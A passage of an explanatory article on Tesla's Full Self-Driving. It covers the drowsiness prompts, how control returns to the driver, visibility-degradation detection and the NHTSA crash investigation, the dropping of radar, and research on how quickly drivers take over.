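Electrek worries about false alarms because an unnecessary swerve can cause a crash more easily than unnecessary braking. When the feature launched, Tesla had not said whether drivers could turn it off. It is also unclear whether the feature works for drivers suspended from Full Self-Driving. Tesla describes it as an active safety feature, and suspended drivers keep those, but it works by turning on the software they have lost access to.

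### "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD"

Tesla's drowsiness message raises the same conflict before FSD is on. It appeared in September 2025 with software version 2025.32.3, along with another message for drivers who drift in their lane: "Lane drift detected. Let FSD assist so you can stay focused." MobileSyrup's *New Tesla notification suggests drowsy drivers use Full Self-Driving* (2025) credits the discovery to a hacker who follows Tesla's development, as WIRED had reported.

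Both messages appear during manual driving. Tesla already had a separate, plainer distraction warning for when FSD is off, which vibrates the steering wheel or sounds a chime. According to Tesla, the warning's text is only an instruction to pay attention to the road. The drowsiness message also includes a product recommendation, and Futurism called it an advertisement.

The safety objection is more serious. Topka of NHTSA doubted that drowsy drivers can supervise FSD and warned that the message could encourage drivers to rely too much on the system. She also thought the message implied that FSD could operate safely without continuous monitoring, which would contradict its status as a Level 2 system.

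A year later Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, took up the complaint in a letter to the US transportation secretary. He distinguishes between the two messages in *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (Office of Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi, 2026). Suggesting assistance to an alert driver who drifts for a moment "is one thing", he writes, but offering it to a drowsy one raises "a fundamentally different safety question". That seems right, because the alert driver can still supervise. Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Shepardson's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* (2026).

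Tesla's case has to be inferred from its other statements. Electrek notes that the company often posts about drivers feeling more rested with FSD. Musk says that FSD "enables safer mobility" for older people. Osmonbekov (2026) replies in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* that those who need it most may be the least able to supervise it. A commentary quoted by CleanTechnica (2025) makes the general argument that the car offers help "precisely when human performance is compromised".

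Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Navigates to Safety in a Medical Emergency* (2026) describes a man who developed severe chest pain while driving from Atlanta to Birmingham, Alabama, with FSD on. His son remotely rerouted the car to the nearest hospital, and doctors later said that this probably helped save the man's life. NHTSA had objected in 2024 when Tesla reposted a similar story about a 13-mile drive during a heart attack. According to KSL's *US agency raises concerns about Tesla Full Self-Driving social media posts*, Tesla answered that it already tells drivers the car is not autonomous and that they must remain vigilant.

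These stories show that assistance can help a driver in trouble, but they don't show whether tired people crash less often with FSD than without it. Someone determined to drive home half asleep is probably safer with software that holds the lane and a camera that may notice closed eyes. But suggesting FSD to a tired driver makes them less safe if they would otherwise have stopped for a nap.

Electrek argues that Tesla should respond to drowsiness by pulling the car over and making the driver put their hands on the wheel. That would suit a driver who nods off under FSD better than one who is already steering by hand when the message appears, for whom a suggestion to take a break would be simpler. Tesla gives much the same advice in the disclaimer to its own hospital story, telling anyone who has a medical emergency while driving to pull over safely, stop the vehicle and call 911.

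## How does the car detect conditions it cannot handle and return control?

A driver who ignores enough attention alerts loses FSD for the rest of the drive. Control can also return to an attentive driver when FSD cannot handle the conditions. The driver may anticipate the problem and take over unprompted, or the car may detect it and issue a takeover request. FSD may also fail without alerting the driver, who then regains control only by noticing the failure.

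An unprompted takeover and a silent failure can look the same afterwards, since in both the driver brakes and no alert has sounded. They differ in how much time the driver has. A driver who switches FSD off before a messy construction zone can choose when to do it, while one who realises that the car isn't slowing for a stopped lorry has only seconds to react.

### Taking over without a request

The driver can switch FSD off by pressing the brake, turning the steering wheel firmly or, depending on the model, pressing a button on the wheel or pushing the drive stalk. The brake suits most emergencies because it also slows the car.

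When the driver turns the wheel, the software has to judge by force whether they are taking over. A light turn only shows that the driver's hands are on the wheel, while a stronger one ends FSD. The driver pushes against the steering motor until it gives way, and the force still on the wheel can then turn the car further than intended. Cancelling with a button or stalk avoids that jerk, but it doesn't slow or steer the car, so it makes sense only when there is no immediate danger.

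Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, a page of the owner's manual, warns that the Model Y "can suddenly swerve even when driving conditions appear normal and straightforward". The page lists situations that may need intervention, including debris in the road, multi-lane turns, merges onto fast roads, and ramps or open doors sticking out from other vehicles. Tesla adds that these are only a fraction of the possibilities, which is honest but gives the driver little help in deciding when to take over.

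### When the car issues a takeover request

When FSD can no longer steer, the car chimes and displays "Take over immediately". Under J3016, a Level 3 system is expected to keep driving for several seconds after such a message, but the standard sets no minimum time for a Level 2 system such as FSD.

Tesla doesn't publish what the car does with its speed and steering while the message is showing. It could hold its last planned path and slow down gently, or it could stop steering almost at once. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a 24-part letter the regulator sent to Tesla on 2 July, includes a question about any braking, slowing or steering at or before the moment FSD switches off in poor visibility. Until this is public, a driver who sees the message should assume that FSD has already stopped steering.

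A takeover request also depends on the car detecting that something is wrong. A dead camera is fairly easy to detect because it sends no picture. Dirt on a lens is harder, but software can look for a patch that stays in the same part of the image while the scene moves past. In glare, fog and dust, the camera still sends a picture, but one that shows less of the road than it should.

### What glare, fog and dust take from the picture

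Cameras detect a car ahead by its contrast with whatever is behind it. Suppose a dark car has a brightness of 100 units and the road behind it 200, so the car is 50% darker. If light from a low sun scatters in the lens and windscreen and adds 1,800 units to both, the car measures 1,900 and the road 2,000, a difference of only 5%. If the sensor can't record anything above 1,500, both are recorded as 1,500 and the car disappears from the picture. Shortening the exposure can bring the values back within range, but it doesn't remove the scattered light.

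Fog works differently, because the loss grows with distance. Droplets scatter light from the car out of the camera's view and scatter other light into it. In even fog, contrast falls exponentially:

C = C₀ × e^(−βd)

Here C₀ is the contrast close up, d is the distance in metres, and β measures how thick the fog is. With β at 0.02 per metre, a car keeps 37% of its contrast at 50 metres, 14% at 100 metres, and 5% at 150 metres, roughly where people lose sight of it. At 70 mph a Tesla covers those 150 metres in 4.8 seconds.

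Airborne dust scatters light in much the same way, but a thick, local cloud of it can appear suddenly and hide a vehicle that the cameras were tracking a second earlier.

NHTSA limits the term "reduced visibility" to conditions that the vehicle cannot clear. Wipers can deal with ordinary rain, headlights with darkness, and an exposure change with some bright lights. When these measures don't work, the car needs a way to recognise that its view has become too poor.

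### How software turns a poor picture into a warning

Tesla calls the software that detects conditions the car cannot handle a degradation detection system. Tesla developed it in 2021, when the company began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the current stage of the regulator's investigation.

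NHTSA's July letter names two versions, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". Tesla hasn't explained publicly how either works, but NHTSA's questions suggest that they use a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new ones into categories. The agency asks for the size of the training, validation and test datasets, the number of examples with fog, glare and dust, the classification threshold, and counts of correct and incorrect results.

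To build a classifier of this kind, developers usually collect road images and label them as clear or degraded, perhaps with a tag for the cause. A neural network learns which patterns go with each label, such as a washed-out patch around the sun or blurred distant edges. It then gives each new frame a score between 0 and 1, with a higher score meaning a closer resemblance to the degraded examples. The software may average the scores over a second or so, so that a single flash of sunlight doesn't set off an alert. If the result passes a threshold, the car responds.

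Judging only by the name "Ranker", the newer version may order scenes by severity instead of giving a yes or no. It is probably the update that Tesla began developing on 28 June 2024. NHTSA points out that this was the day after Tesla reported a fatal crash from November 2023. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when the update had reached cars or which cars had it.

Detecting a poor view and telling the driver about it are separate steps. In its first letter to Tesla about these crashes, *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), NHTSA asked the company to count three kinds of visibility alerts: visual, visual with sound, and "non-driver facing". The last kind would include cases where the car records a degraded view internally but the driver sees and hears nothing.

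The alert drivers see is called "FSD Degraded". In 2024 Tesla changed it from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any tests of how the change affected drivers' ability to respond. The change came after the death in November 2023, so it can't have contributed to it.

A yellow notice is reasonable if FSD can still cope with slightly hazy conditions, because red and a chime suggest an emergency. But the notice is silent, so the driver has to look at the screen to see it, while the cabin camera is there to make sure the driver looks at the road. A driver who carefully watches the road may therefore miss the notice, and low sun makes any screen harder to read. A quiet chime with the yellow notice would have dealt with both problems.

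### How sensitive should the warning be?

Any threshold for warning the driver will produce some false alerts and miss some dangerous conditions. Raising it reduces false alerts but misses more dangerous conditions. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 drives, 20 involve dangerous glare. A sensitive setting catches 18 of the 20 and gives 500 false alerts on other drives, while a less sensitive setting catches 12 and gives 50 false alerts.

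| | Sensitive setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous drives with an alert | 18 | 12 |
| Dangerous drives without an alert | 2 | 8 |
| False alerts | 500 | 50 |
| All alerts | 518 | 62 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 18 ÷ 518, about 3% | 12 ÷ 62, about 19% |

Even the sensitive setting gives no alert on 95% of harmless drives. Most of its alerts are still false, because dangerous glare is so rare that the other 5% of harmless drives far outnumber the dangerous ones.

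For someone who makes two drives a day, the sensitive setting would produce about 38 alerts a year, about one of them genuine. The stricter setting would produce four or five, again with about one genuine. It would be more pleasant to use, but it would miss four times as many dangerous drives, or 800 instead of 200 in every million drives.

The better setting depends on how often drivers act on the alerts. If they act on every alert under both settings, the sensitive one protects 18 drives and the stricter one 12. But if dozens of false alerts lead drivers to act on only 60% of the sensitive setting's alerts, it protects about 11 drives, slightly fewer than the stricter one. The sensitive setting protects more drives only if drivers act on more than two-thirds of its alerts.

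False alarms do more harm if the car also brakes for them. NHTSA has asked Tesla about every change since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the slowdowns they cause, and whether these changes made the system miss more real cases. The agency evidently suspects such a trade-off, though its question doesn't establish that Tesla made one.

Unnecessary braking may be less dangerous than it feels. On the day NHTSA sent the letter, it also closed a 2022 inquiry into unexpected deceleration in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). That inquiry did not concern visibility alerts, but its outcome weakens the argument that a carmaker must put avoiding false alarms ahead of nearly everything else.

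Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires a better classifier or better sensor data, and Tesla has made two large changes to its sensing system.

### Dropping radar

Until 2021, Teslas had a front radar as well as cameras. Radar sends out radio waves and uses the echo's delay to measure the distance to an object and the change in its frequency to measure the closing speed. The waves are a few millimetres long, far larger than a fog droplet, so they pass through fog and dust with little loss, and sun glare doesn't affect them.

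Tesla began removing the radar in May 2021 and the short-range ultrasonic sensors in 2022, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026). It also switched off the radar in older cars. Some Tesla engineers reportedly warned Elon Musk that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes, and he overruled them.

Musk had substantive reasons for wanting to rely on cameras alone. The radars of the time measured distance well but direction poorly, so a metal sign above the road could return much the same echo as a stopped car beneath it. Ignoring stationary echoes would keep the software from braking for signs, but could make it miss a stopped fire engine. The software also had to choose which sensor to use when the radar and cameras disagreed. In private messages that Electrek published, Musk argued that vision had improved so much that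 adding radar made the combined signal worse, and that cameras alone would be safer.

Musk conceded in the same exchange that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said that no such radar existed. Electrek disputes this and notes that high-resolution imaging radar is now common. The critics have the stronger argument here. Even if Musk was right in 2021, his case against poor radar doesn't explain why Tesla still does without good radar. Cost might explain it, or the difficulty of retraining the network for a new sensor.

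During the investigation, Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". Electrek thinks it almost certainly analyzes situations that radar catches and cameras miss, but the title alone is weak evidence for that. NHTSA's interest is better evidence, because its staff have the document. The agency describes it as "particularly relevant" to changes in degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, and wants the test records and internal messages behind it. The contents remain confidential.

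### "Direct photon counting"

Tesla has also tried to make the cameras work better in glare. On an earnings call in April 2025, it said it had developed a "direct photon-counting" capability that eliminates the loss of performance in glare. The statement appears in NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the document that closed the first stage of the investigation. The document that opened the second stage has the same title.

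A camera sensor converts the light hitting each pixel into electric charge. An ordinary camera then processes these readings into a picture that looks natural to people, which may compress the brightest areas until they lose detail. The phrase "photon counting" suggests that Tesla's network uses the readings before that processing. If so, it could detect a car that the sensor recorded but the processing would have washed out.

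This could be a real improvement, but if a pixel has already reached its maximum, the raw reading contains no more detail than the processed one. In fog or dust, contrast is lost before the light reaches the lens, so no method of reading the sensor can fully restore it. Tesla's manual is also more cautious than the earnings call, and still lists direct sun among the conditions that can "significantly degrade performance", along with rain, snow, fog and low light.

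NHTSA has asked which cars and software versions have the feature, and whether it would have helped in each of the crashes under investigation. It also asks whether Tesla adjusted the thresholds of either Vision Failsafe version because of the feature. A company that believes it has solved glare might raise the threshold for warning about it. If the company overestimated the improvement, drivers would get fewer alerts without a matching gain in camera visibility.

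### The investigation of crashes in poor visibility

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024 after four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the cars killed a pedestrian, and another crash caused a reported injury, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). The evaluation covered about 2.4 million vehicles at the time.

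On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* explains that the agency must take this step before it can seek a recall. The case had grown to about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, still with one death. The agency is also looking at six more recent incidents that may be related.

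NHTSA also changed how it described the suspected defect. In 2024 it cited a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility, and by 2026 it cited a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver. The newer description is narrower and suits a Level 2 system, because FSD isn't expected to see through dust and the complaint is that the driver wasn't warned in time that it couldn't.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's replies revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each of those, NHTSA writes, FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path".

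Tesla began work on an update to its degradation detection the day after it reported a death. By Tesla's own analysis, the update may have affected three of the nine incidents if it had been on the cars at the time. Even if it had prevented all three, it would have made no difference to the other six.

The nine crashes are much better evidence of how the warnings fail than of how often they fail. Nine is a small number among 3.2 million vehicles, and calculating a crash rate would require the miles driven in glare and fog. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all crashes with FSD on in a uniform way, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting for part of the period.

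NHTSA infers from the reported circumstances that the drivers may have been unaware either that conditions had impaired FSD or that it was their job to step in. The agency had already written in 2024 that drivers may not know they are responsible for judging where and when the system is suitable.

### The intervals that Tesla has not disclosed

A warning is useful only if it leaves the driver enough time to respond. The July letter divides that time into intervals, none of which Tesla has made public.

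| Interval | Original due date for Tesla's answer | Extended date |
|---|---|---|
| From the obscuring condition coming into view to the system recognising it | 12 August 2026 | None |
| From recognition to the decision to stay on or switch off | 12 August 2026 | None |
| From first detection to an alert | 12 August 2026 | None |
| From the alert to disengagement | 12 August 2026 | None |
| From the last visibility alert to the crash, for each crash | 12 August 2026 | 23 September 2026 |

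In an example with invented figures, a Tesla enters fog at 70 mph with a stopped car 150 metres past the edge of the fog. The system takes two seconds to recognise the fog, one more to alert the driver, and another two to switch off. By the time of the alert, the Tesla has travelled 94 metres and is 56 metres, or 1.8 seconds, from the stopped car. Hard braking from 70 mph takes about 60 metres even if the driver reacts instantly, so the alert comes too late for braking to prevent the crash, even though it comes before both the disengagement and the crash.

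If the system recognised the fog in half a second instead of two, the driver would have 103 metres left when the alert came. The driver would then have about 1.4 seconds to react before having to brake hard, which might be enough for an attentive driver.

NHTSA counts a crash in this investigation if FSD was on at any time in the 15 seconds before impact, even if FSD had already handed control back to the driver.

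Tesla asked for more time to answer eight of NHTSA's 24 requests, and the agency agreed on 6 August (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The eight include the questions about photon counting, "Radar Saves Us", the individual crashes and the trade-offs from reducing false alarms. The other answers, including those on the first four intervals and the change from red to yellow, were still due on 12 August. Both deadlines have passed, but as of early December 2026 there is no public sign of Tesla's answers, a recall or a decision to close the case.

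The answers may never become public. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its first reply confidential permanently. It argued that competitors could use them to improve their own technology and "nefarious actors" could use them to smear its brand. A later reply has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla then sought the same protection for data on 22 reported incidents, and in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), it did so for data on eight.

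Some of this confidentiality is fair, because training data and algorithms are valuable and crash files can identify people. It is much harder to justify withholding the number of seconds between an alert and a disengagement, which drivers could use in fog and which seems of little value to a competitor.

### Why a missed car raises no alarm

A system in difficulty often registers its own uncertainty. Software that detects objects typically gives each one a confidence score, perhaps 0.95 for a car ahead and 0.4 for a shape that might be a pedestrian. A low score can make the car slow down or warn the driver.

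But the software scores only the objects it detects. If it detects five cars with a score of 0.95 each and misses a sixth, the average is still 0.95. The missed car gets no score, and the output for its stretch of road is the same as for an empty road, so a program that checks for low scores won't detect the error.

FSD's end-to-end network doesn't make this easier, because a washed-out picture of a road with a car in it may closely resemble the many pictures of empty roads in its training data. The network can then strongly favour continuing at the same speed, so a strong preference for an action isn't evidence that the picture is complete.

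Losing track of a vehicle is different from never detecting it, though NHTSA mentions them together. If the cameras have followed a car for several seconds and it disappears into a cloud of dust, the earlier images are evidence that the car is still there. The software can keep the car in memory, slow down and alert the driver. If it never detected the car, it has no earlier images to indicate that the road isn't empty.

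Degradation detection checks whether the cameras could see a car if one were there. This is sensible, but it helps only when the cause of the failure is visible in the image. On a clear afternoon, the software may still fail to recognise a loading ramp sticking out from a lorry. The check would correctly find nothing wrong with the image, so the driver would get no warning.

A second type of sensor can expose some of these errors. If a radar detects an object 60 metres ahead and the cameras find nothing there, the conflict is a reason for caution. Musk's argument against radar concerned the accuracy of the combined picture, but conflicting readings from sensors that fail for different reasons are also useful as a warning. They would also cause false alarms, such as when the radar picks up an echo from an overhead sign, so engineers would again have to choose a threshold.

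This pattern predates FSD. In an earlier analysis of Autopilot crashes, NHTSA identified 211 in which the front of a Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle in its path. The agency described the danger as an inattentive driver in a car that encounters something Autopilot cannot detect or respond to.

With FSD, the remaining safeguard is the driver's own view of the road, which these conditions also impair. Low sun dazzles people as well as cameras, and fog hides the same stopped car from both. Drivers have some advantages, such as a sun visor and the knowledge that a lorry that has just disappeared into dust is still there. Most importantly, they can slow down when visibility is poor, without waiting for an alert. A driver who can't see far enough ahead to stop should assume that the cameras can't either.

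## How quickly and how well do drivers take over?

A driver who sees that FSD isn't braking for a stopped lorry has to react quickly and choose the right response. Researchers have timed thousands of takeovers, mostly in simulators and mostly after a clear takeover request. FSD can fail without issuing one, so these results apply only roughly to it.

### The stages of a takeover

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a review of takeover experiments, lists the steps as perceiving a signal, processing it, choosing a response, getting hands and feet into position, and acting. The table rearranges these slightly and adds the period after the first action, when the driver still has to get the car under control.

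| Stage | What the driver does | What researchers can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Hears an alert or sees that something is wrong | When the eyes first move |
| Look | Turns back to the road | When the eyes reach the road |
| Understand | Works out what is ahead and what other traffic is doing | Mirror checks, but mostly a matter of inference |
| Choose | Decides whether to brake, steer or do both | Little, until the driver acts |
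| Act | Takes hold of the wheel or moves a foot, then brakes or steers | Hand position, steering angle, pedal position |
| Stabilise | Corrects speed and position until the danger has passed | Peak braking, lane position, distance to other cars |

A driver who is already watching the road can skip the second stage. Understanding the situation may still take a while, because the driver has to judge both the road and what FSD is about to do. A driver who sees a stopped car ahead may reasonably wait a moment for FSD to brake, since it usually does, but waiting leaves less time to respond if it doesn't.

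### Why a fast takeover can be a poor one

The stages of a takeover overlap, and a startled driver can grab the wheel before understanding why. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) therefore distinguishes being physically ready to drive from consciously controlling the car. The time people take to get physically ready varies little between traffic situations, probably because the movement is close to a reflex.

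Researchers usually count a driver's first conscious input as turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10%. This rule is practical, but a panicked jerk of the wheel also meets it. Liang and colleagues call a response "rush control" when drivers have to make it before they have finished thinking it through.

A faster takeover can be more dangerous. Suppose two drivers look up from their phones and see a stopped car. One swerves left after 0.9 seconds without checking the next lane, where there is a motorcycle, and may kill somebody. The other takes two seconds, sees the motorcycle and brakes. At 70 mph, a car pointing 5 degrees away from its lane moves sideways at 2.7 metres per second and crosses a lane in about 1.3 seconds.

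Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which drivers with little time or a heavy mental load responded quickly but dangerously, braking or steering too hard. They warn that a short takeover time can be a sign of danger, because people react fastest in emergencies.

In one experiment, drivers took longer to move their arms from another task back to the controls than to perceive and process the signal to take over. That is a good reason for Tesla's rule that drivers who let go of the wheel must keep their hands free.

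### What 129 studies found

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Each study had to measure the time from a takeover request, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. Most studies tested several conditions, which gave 520 average takeover times. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. A car at 70 mph travels 85 metres in that time.

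The slowest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, which gave participants little reason to hurry. One of the fastest averages, 0.87 seconds, came from an experiment in which participants only had to brake when they saw a red stop sign.

To find out what lengthens a takeover, the researchers compared pairs of conditions, each pair from the same study, so that differences between studies could not distort the result.

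| Change in conditions | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | 1.35 s slower |
| Holding a device | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with being alert* | 1.19 s slower |
| Other traffic nearby* | 0.49 s slower |
| Visual task with the hands free | 0.29 s slower |
| Being able to anticipate the request* | 0.54 s faster |
| Getting a takeover request, compared with none | 0.58 s faster |
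| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 s faster |
| Audible request, compared with a purely visual one* | 1.41 s faster |

*Based on five or fewer studies.

Drivers with a larger time budget take longer to respond because they use the extra time to check mirrors or sit up properly. The average takeover time therefore reflects how fast drivers chose to respond as well as how fast they could. This may also explain why age had no consistent effect. Older people tend to react more slowly, but they may compensate by driving more cautiously or getting less absorbed in other tasks.

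The delay caused by a handheld device matters more with FSD because FSD's alerts about phone use can be slow. At 70 mph, a car travels 42 metres in the extra 1.33 seconds.

Within the same study, drivers took over faster when they received a takeover request. Across different studies, the average takeover time was longer with a request (2.75 seconds) than without one (2.40 seconds). That comparison can mislead because studies without requests tended to involve Level 2 systems, whose drivers were already supposed to be watching the road.

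The researchers also built a statistical model that accounts for several conditions at once. For an urgent problem in traffic, with a Level 2 system, no audible warning and no other task, it predicts an average takeover time of about 2.2 seconds. If the driver is looking at a handheld phone, the prediction rises to 3.0 seconds. At 70 mph, the car travels about 26 metres in that extra time.

Real drivers could easily be slower than these predictions. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Most of the studies had participants take over repeatedly, which made them faster, whereas an FSD owner may go months without an emergency. The averages also leave out people who never responded before the crash. Zhang and colleagues say their results can't be used to estimate the likelihood of a crash or set a safe time budget, because crashes depend on the slowest responses rather than the average.

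### Drivers who were in no hurry

Much of the earlier research concerned emergencies, but Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied routine handovers, like the one before a planned motorway exit. They had 26 people use an automated driving feature in a simulator, once while monitoring it and once while reading a newspaper. The participants were aged 20 to 52, and the simulated speed was 70 mph (Claims Journal, 2017).

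Drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). The car would have travelled 59 metres in the first case and 804 metres in the second. Reading made drivers slower on average and their times more variable.

The drivers were under no time pressure, so the 25.7 seconds doesn't mean that someone would take that long to react to a stopped lorry. The variation in their times is still striking, since the system prompted them each time. Eriksson and Stanton argue that carmakers should design for the whole range of drivers, since a warning that suits the average driver is too short for many others.

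Their review of 25 earlier studies also found that drivers took longer to take over when they had more time. When drivers had 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds, their average takeover times were 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds, respectively.

### Newer reviews and tests in real cars

In a 2025 review of 100 articles, mainly about Level 3 cars, Liang and colleagues found no single takeover time that fits every situation. The effect of age is unsettled, since one study found older drivers slower and another found no significant difference. Most distributions of takeover times have a long tail of slow responses, so the average doesn't reflect many of the drivers who most need a longer warning.

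The review also includes 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. Average times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds by manufacturer, and the overall average was 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from the 129 studies. Manufacturers' test drivers are usually trained and paid to watch for errors, while an owner may be distracted, so these times don't show that takeovers are easy in real cars.

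### What happened in 6,206 everyday takeovers

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) studies ordinary driving with Level 2 systems. Its dataset, ADAS-TO, has 16,446 clips of takeovers by 364 drivers on 2,585 drives, in 99 car models from 23 makes. Each clip lasts 20 seconds, centred on the disengagement, and combines road video with records of speed, steering, pedals and the state of the assistance system.

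The recordings come from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. In about a third of the clips, openpilot controlled the car, and in the rest it recorded while the factory system drove. The results therefore cover a mix of Level 2 systems and do not measure how FSD or its drivers perform.

Drivers often take over for reasons other than danger, such as to turn at a junction or stop at a red light. Wang and Zhou removed unclear cases and clips with turns, lane changes or stops at traffic controls, leaving 6,206 takeovers in which the car stayed in its lane or followed another vehicle. Sorting the clips took some judgement, and team members who relabelled 325 of them without seeing the original labels agreed 79.4% of the time.

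In 65.6% of takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system disengaged. The median gap was 0.08 seconds, in which a car at 70 mph travels about 2.5 metres. Pressing the brake commonly switches these systems off, so the order partly reflects how the cars are designed. These figures don't show how early drivers noticed a problem, or whether an alert prompted them.

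The more worrying result is that time-to-collision often fell lower after the system disengaged than before. Time-to-collision is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed, so a 40-metre gap closing at 10 metres per second gives four seconds. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of them, the minimum time-to-collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. Where drivers braked, the average time-to-collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

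A car travels about 38 metres at 70 mph, or about 13 metres at 25 mph, in the 1.2 seconds before the average margin starts to recover. These aren't reaction distances, because many of the drivers had already begun to brake.

Switching to manual control doesn't end the danger at once. When the car was closing on the one ahead, it took a median of about 2.1 seconds for time-to-collision to return to its earlier level or for the car to stop gaining. Wang and Zhou estimate that about three-quarters of these cases recovered within five seconds.

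### Did the drivers make things worse?

The 78.5% figure doesn't show that the cars would have been safer without the takeovers. The study can't compare each event with what would have happened if the driver had left the system on, and drivers often take over because the gap is already shrinking.

Some simple arithmetic also shows why time-to-collision can fall during a perfectly good response. Wang and Zhou show that it starts to rise only when:

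b > c² ÷ s

Here c is the closing speed, s is the gap, and b is how much harder the driver's car is slowing than the one ahead. With the same 40-metre gap and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, b must exceed 2.5 metres per second squared.

Suppose the driver brakes immediately, but at only 2 metres per second squared relative to the car ahead. Time-to-collision falls from 4 seconds to about 3.9 after 1.1 seconds, then rises. The gap stops shrinking after five seconds, with 15 metres left between the cars. The driver avoids the crash comfortably, but would still count among the 78.5% if the earlier minimum was four seconds.

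Other cases were much closer to a crash. The researchers separately reviewed 749 takeovers selected for signs of danger, such as very hard braking. In 323 of these, the car was rapidly closing on a vehicle ahead. In 40% of those 323, time-to-collision fell below two seconds after the takeover, and in 17% the braking exceeded 5 metres per second squared.

In 97 of the rapid-closing cases, a vehicle plainly visible ahead in the video was missing from the recorded data, appeared there late or had inconsistent values. These mismatches closely resemble silent failures, but they don't prove that the system controlling the car had missed the vehicle, because the researchers could not see which vehicle the factory systems were tracking internally.

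Wang and Zhou also tested whether drivers were more likely to take over when the assistance system let the gap close faster than people normally would. They first modelled how drivers braked after takeovers, then used the model to predict how a person would have handled the preceding second. The more the actual approach exceeded that prediction, the more likely the driver was to take over. Adding this measure only slightly improved predictions of when drivers would take over, so it can't explain most takeovers. Still, the result fits the idea that drivers compare the car's braking with what they would have done themselves.

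### Two seconds or ten

How much a slow takeover matters depends on the time budget, which runs from the warning, or the first visible sign of trouble, to the last moment the driver can avoid a crash. Suppose a car is stopped ahead and hard braking from 70 mph takes 60 metres. The table compares two budgets, using average takeover times that Zhang and colleagues found in experiments of similar urgency.

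| | 2-second budget | 10-second budget |
|---|---|---|
| Distance before hard braking must begin, at 70 mph | 63 m | 313 m |
| Distance before hard braking must begin, at 25 mph | 22 m | 112 m |
| Average takeover time in experiments of similar urgency | 2.25 s | 3.03 s |
| Time to spare | −0.25 s | 6.97 s |

With two seconds to react, the average driver brakes a quarter of a second too late. Because of that delay, a car starting at 70 mph hits the obstacle at about 25 mph, and a car starting at 25 mph hits it at about 15 mph. A driver who responds in 1.14 seconds, the average in the manufacturers' reports, avoids both crashes.

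With ten seconds, the average driver can look around before deciding what to do. After 3.03 seconds, a car at 70 mph is still 278 metres from the obstacle and can stop with about a fifth of the braking force needed in an emergency.

The literature broadly supports the longer budget. According to one earlier review cited by Zhang and colleagues, less than seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver; according to another, ten seconds is adequate. In many experiments, the budget runs until the collision itself, so it looks longer than the budgets in the table. At 70 mph, a driver must brake at least about 1.9 seconds before the car would otherwise hit a stopped vehicle, so seven seconds to a collision leaves only about five for the takeover.

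Liang and colleagues note that beyond some point, giving drivers more time to take over adds little safety, and drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm. They suggest adapting the warning to the driver and the situation, leaving a little time to spare. That makes sense for a Level 3 car that can predict when it will reach its limit, but adjusting the warning time doesn't help if the system doesn't detect the problem.

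When the system fails without warning, the time a driver has to take over depends on when the error becomes recognisable. A car slowing gently from 70 mph, by 2 metres per second every second, has to start braking 245 metres before a stopped queue. Until then, the driver can't tell from the car's behaviour whether it has detected the queue. If the car doesn't brake at that point, the driver has 185 metres, or 5.9 seconds, before hard braking must begin. That is enough for someone who is watching closely, but watching closely gets harder on a long, uneventful drive.

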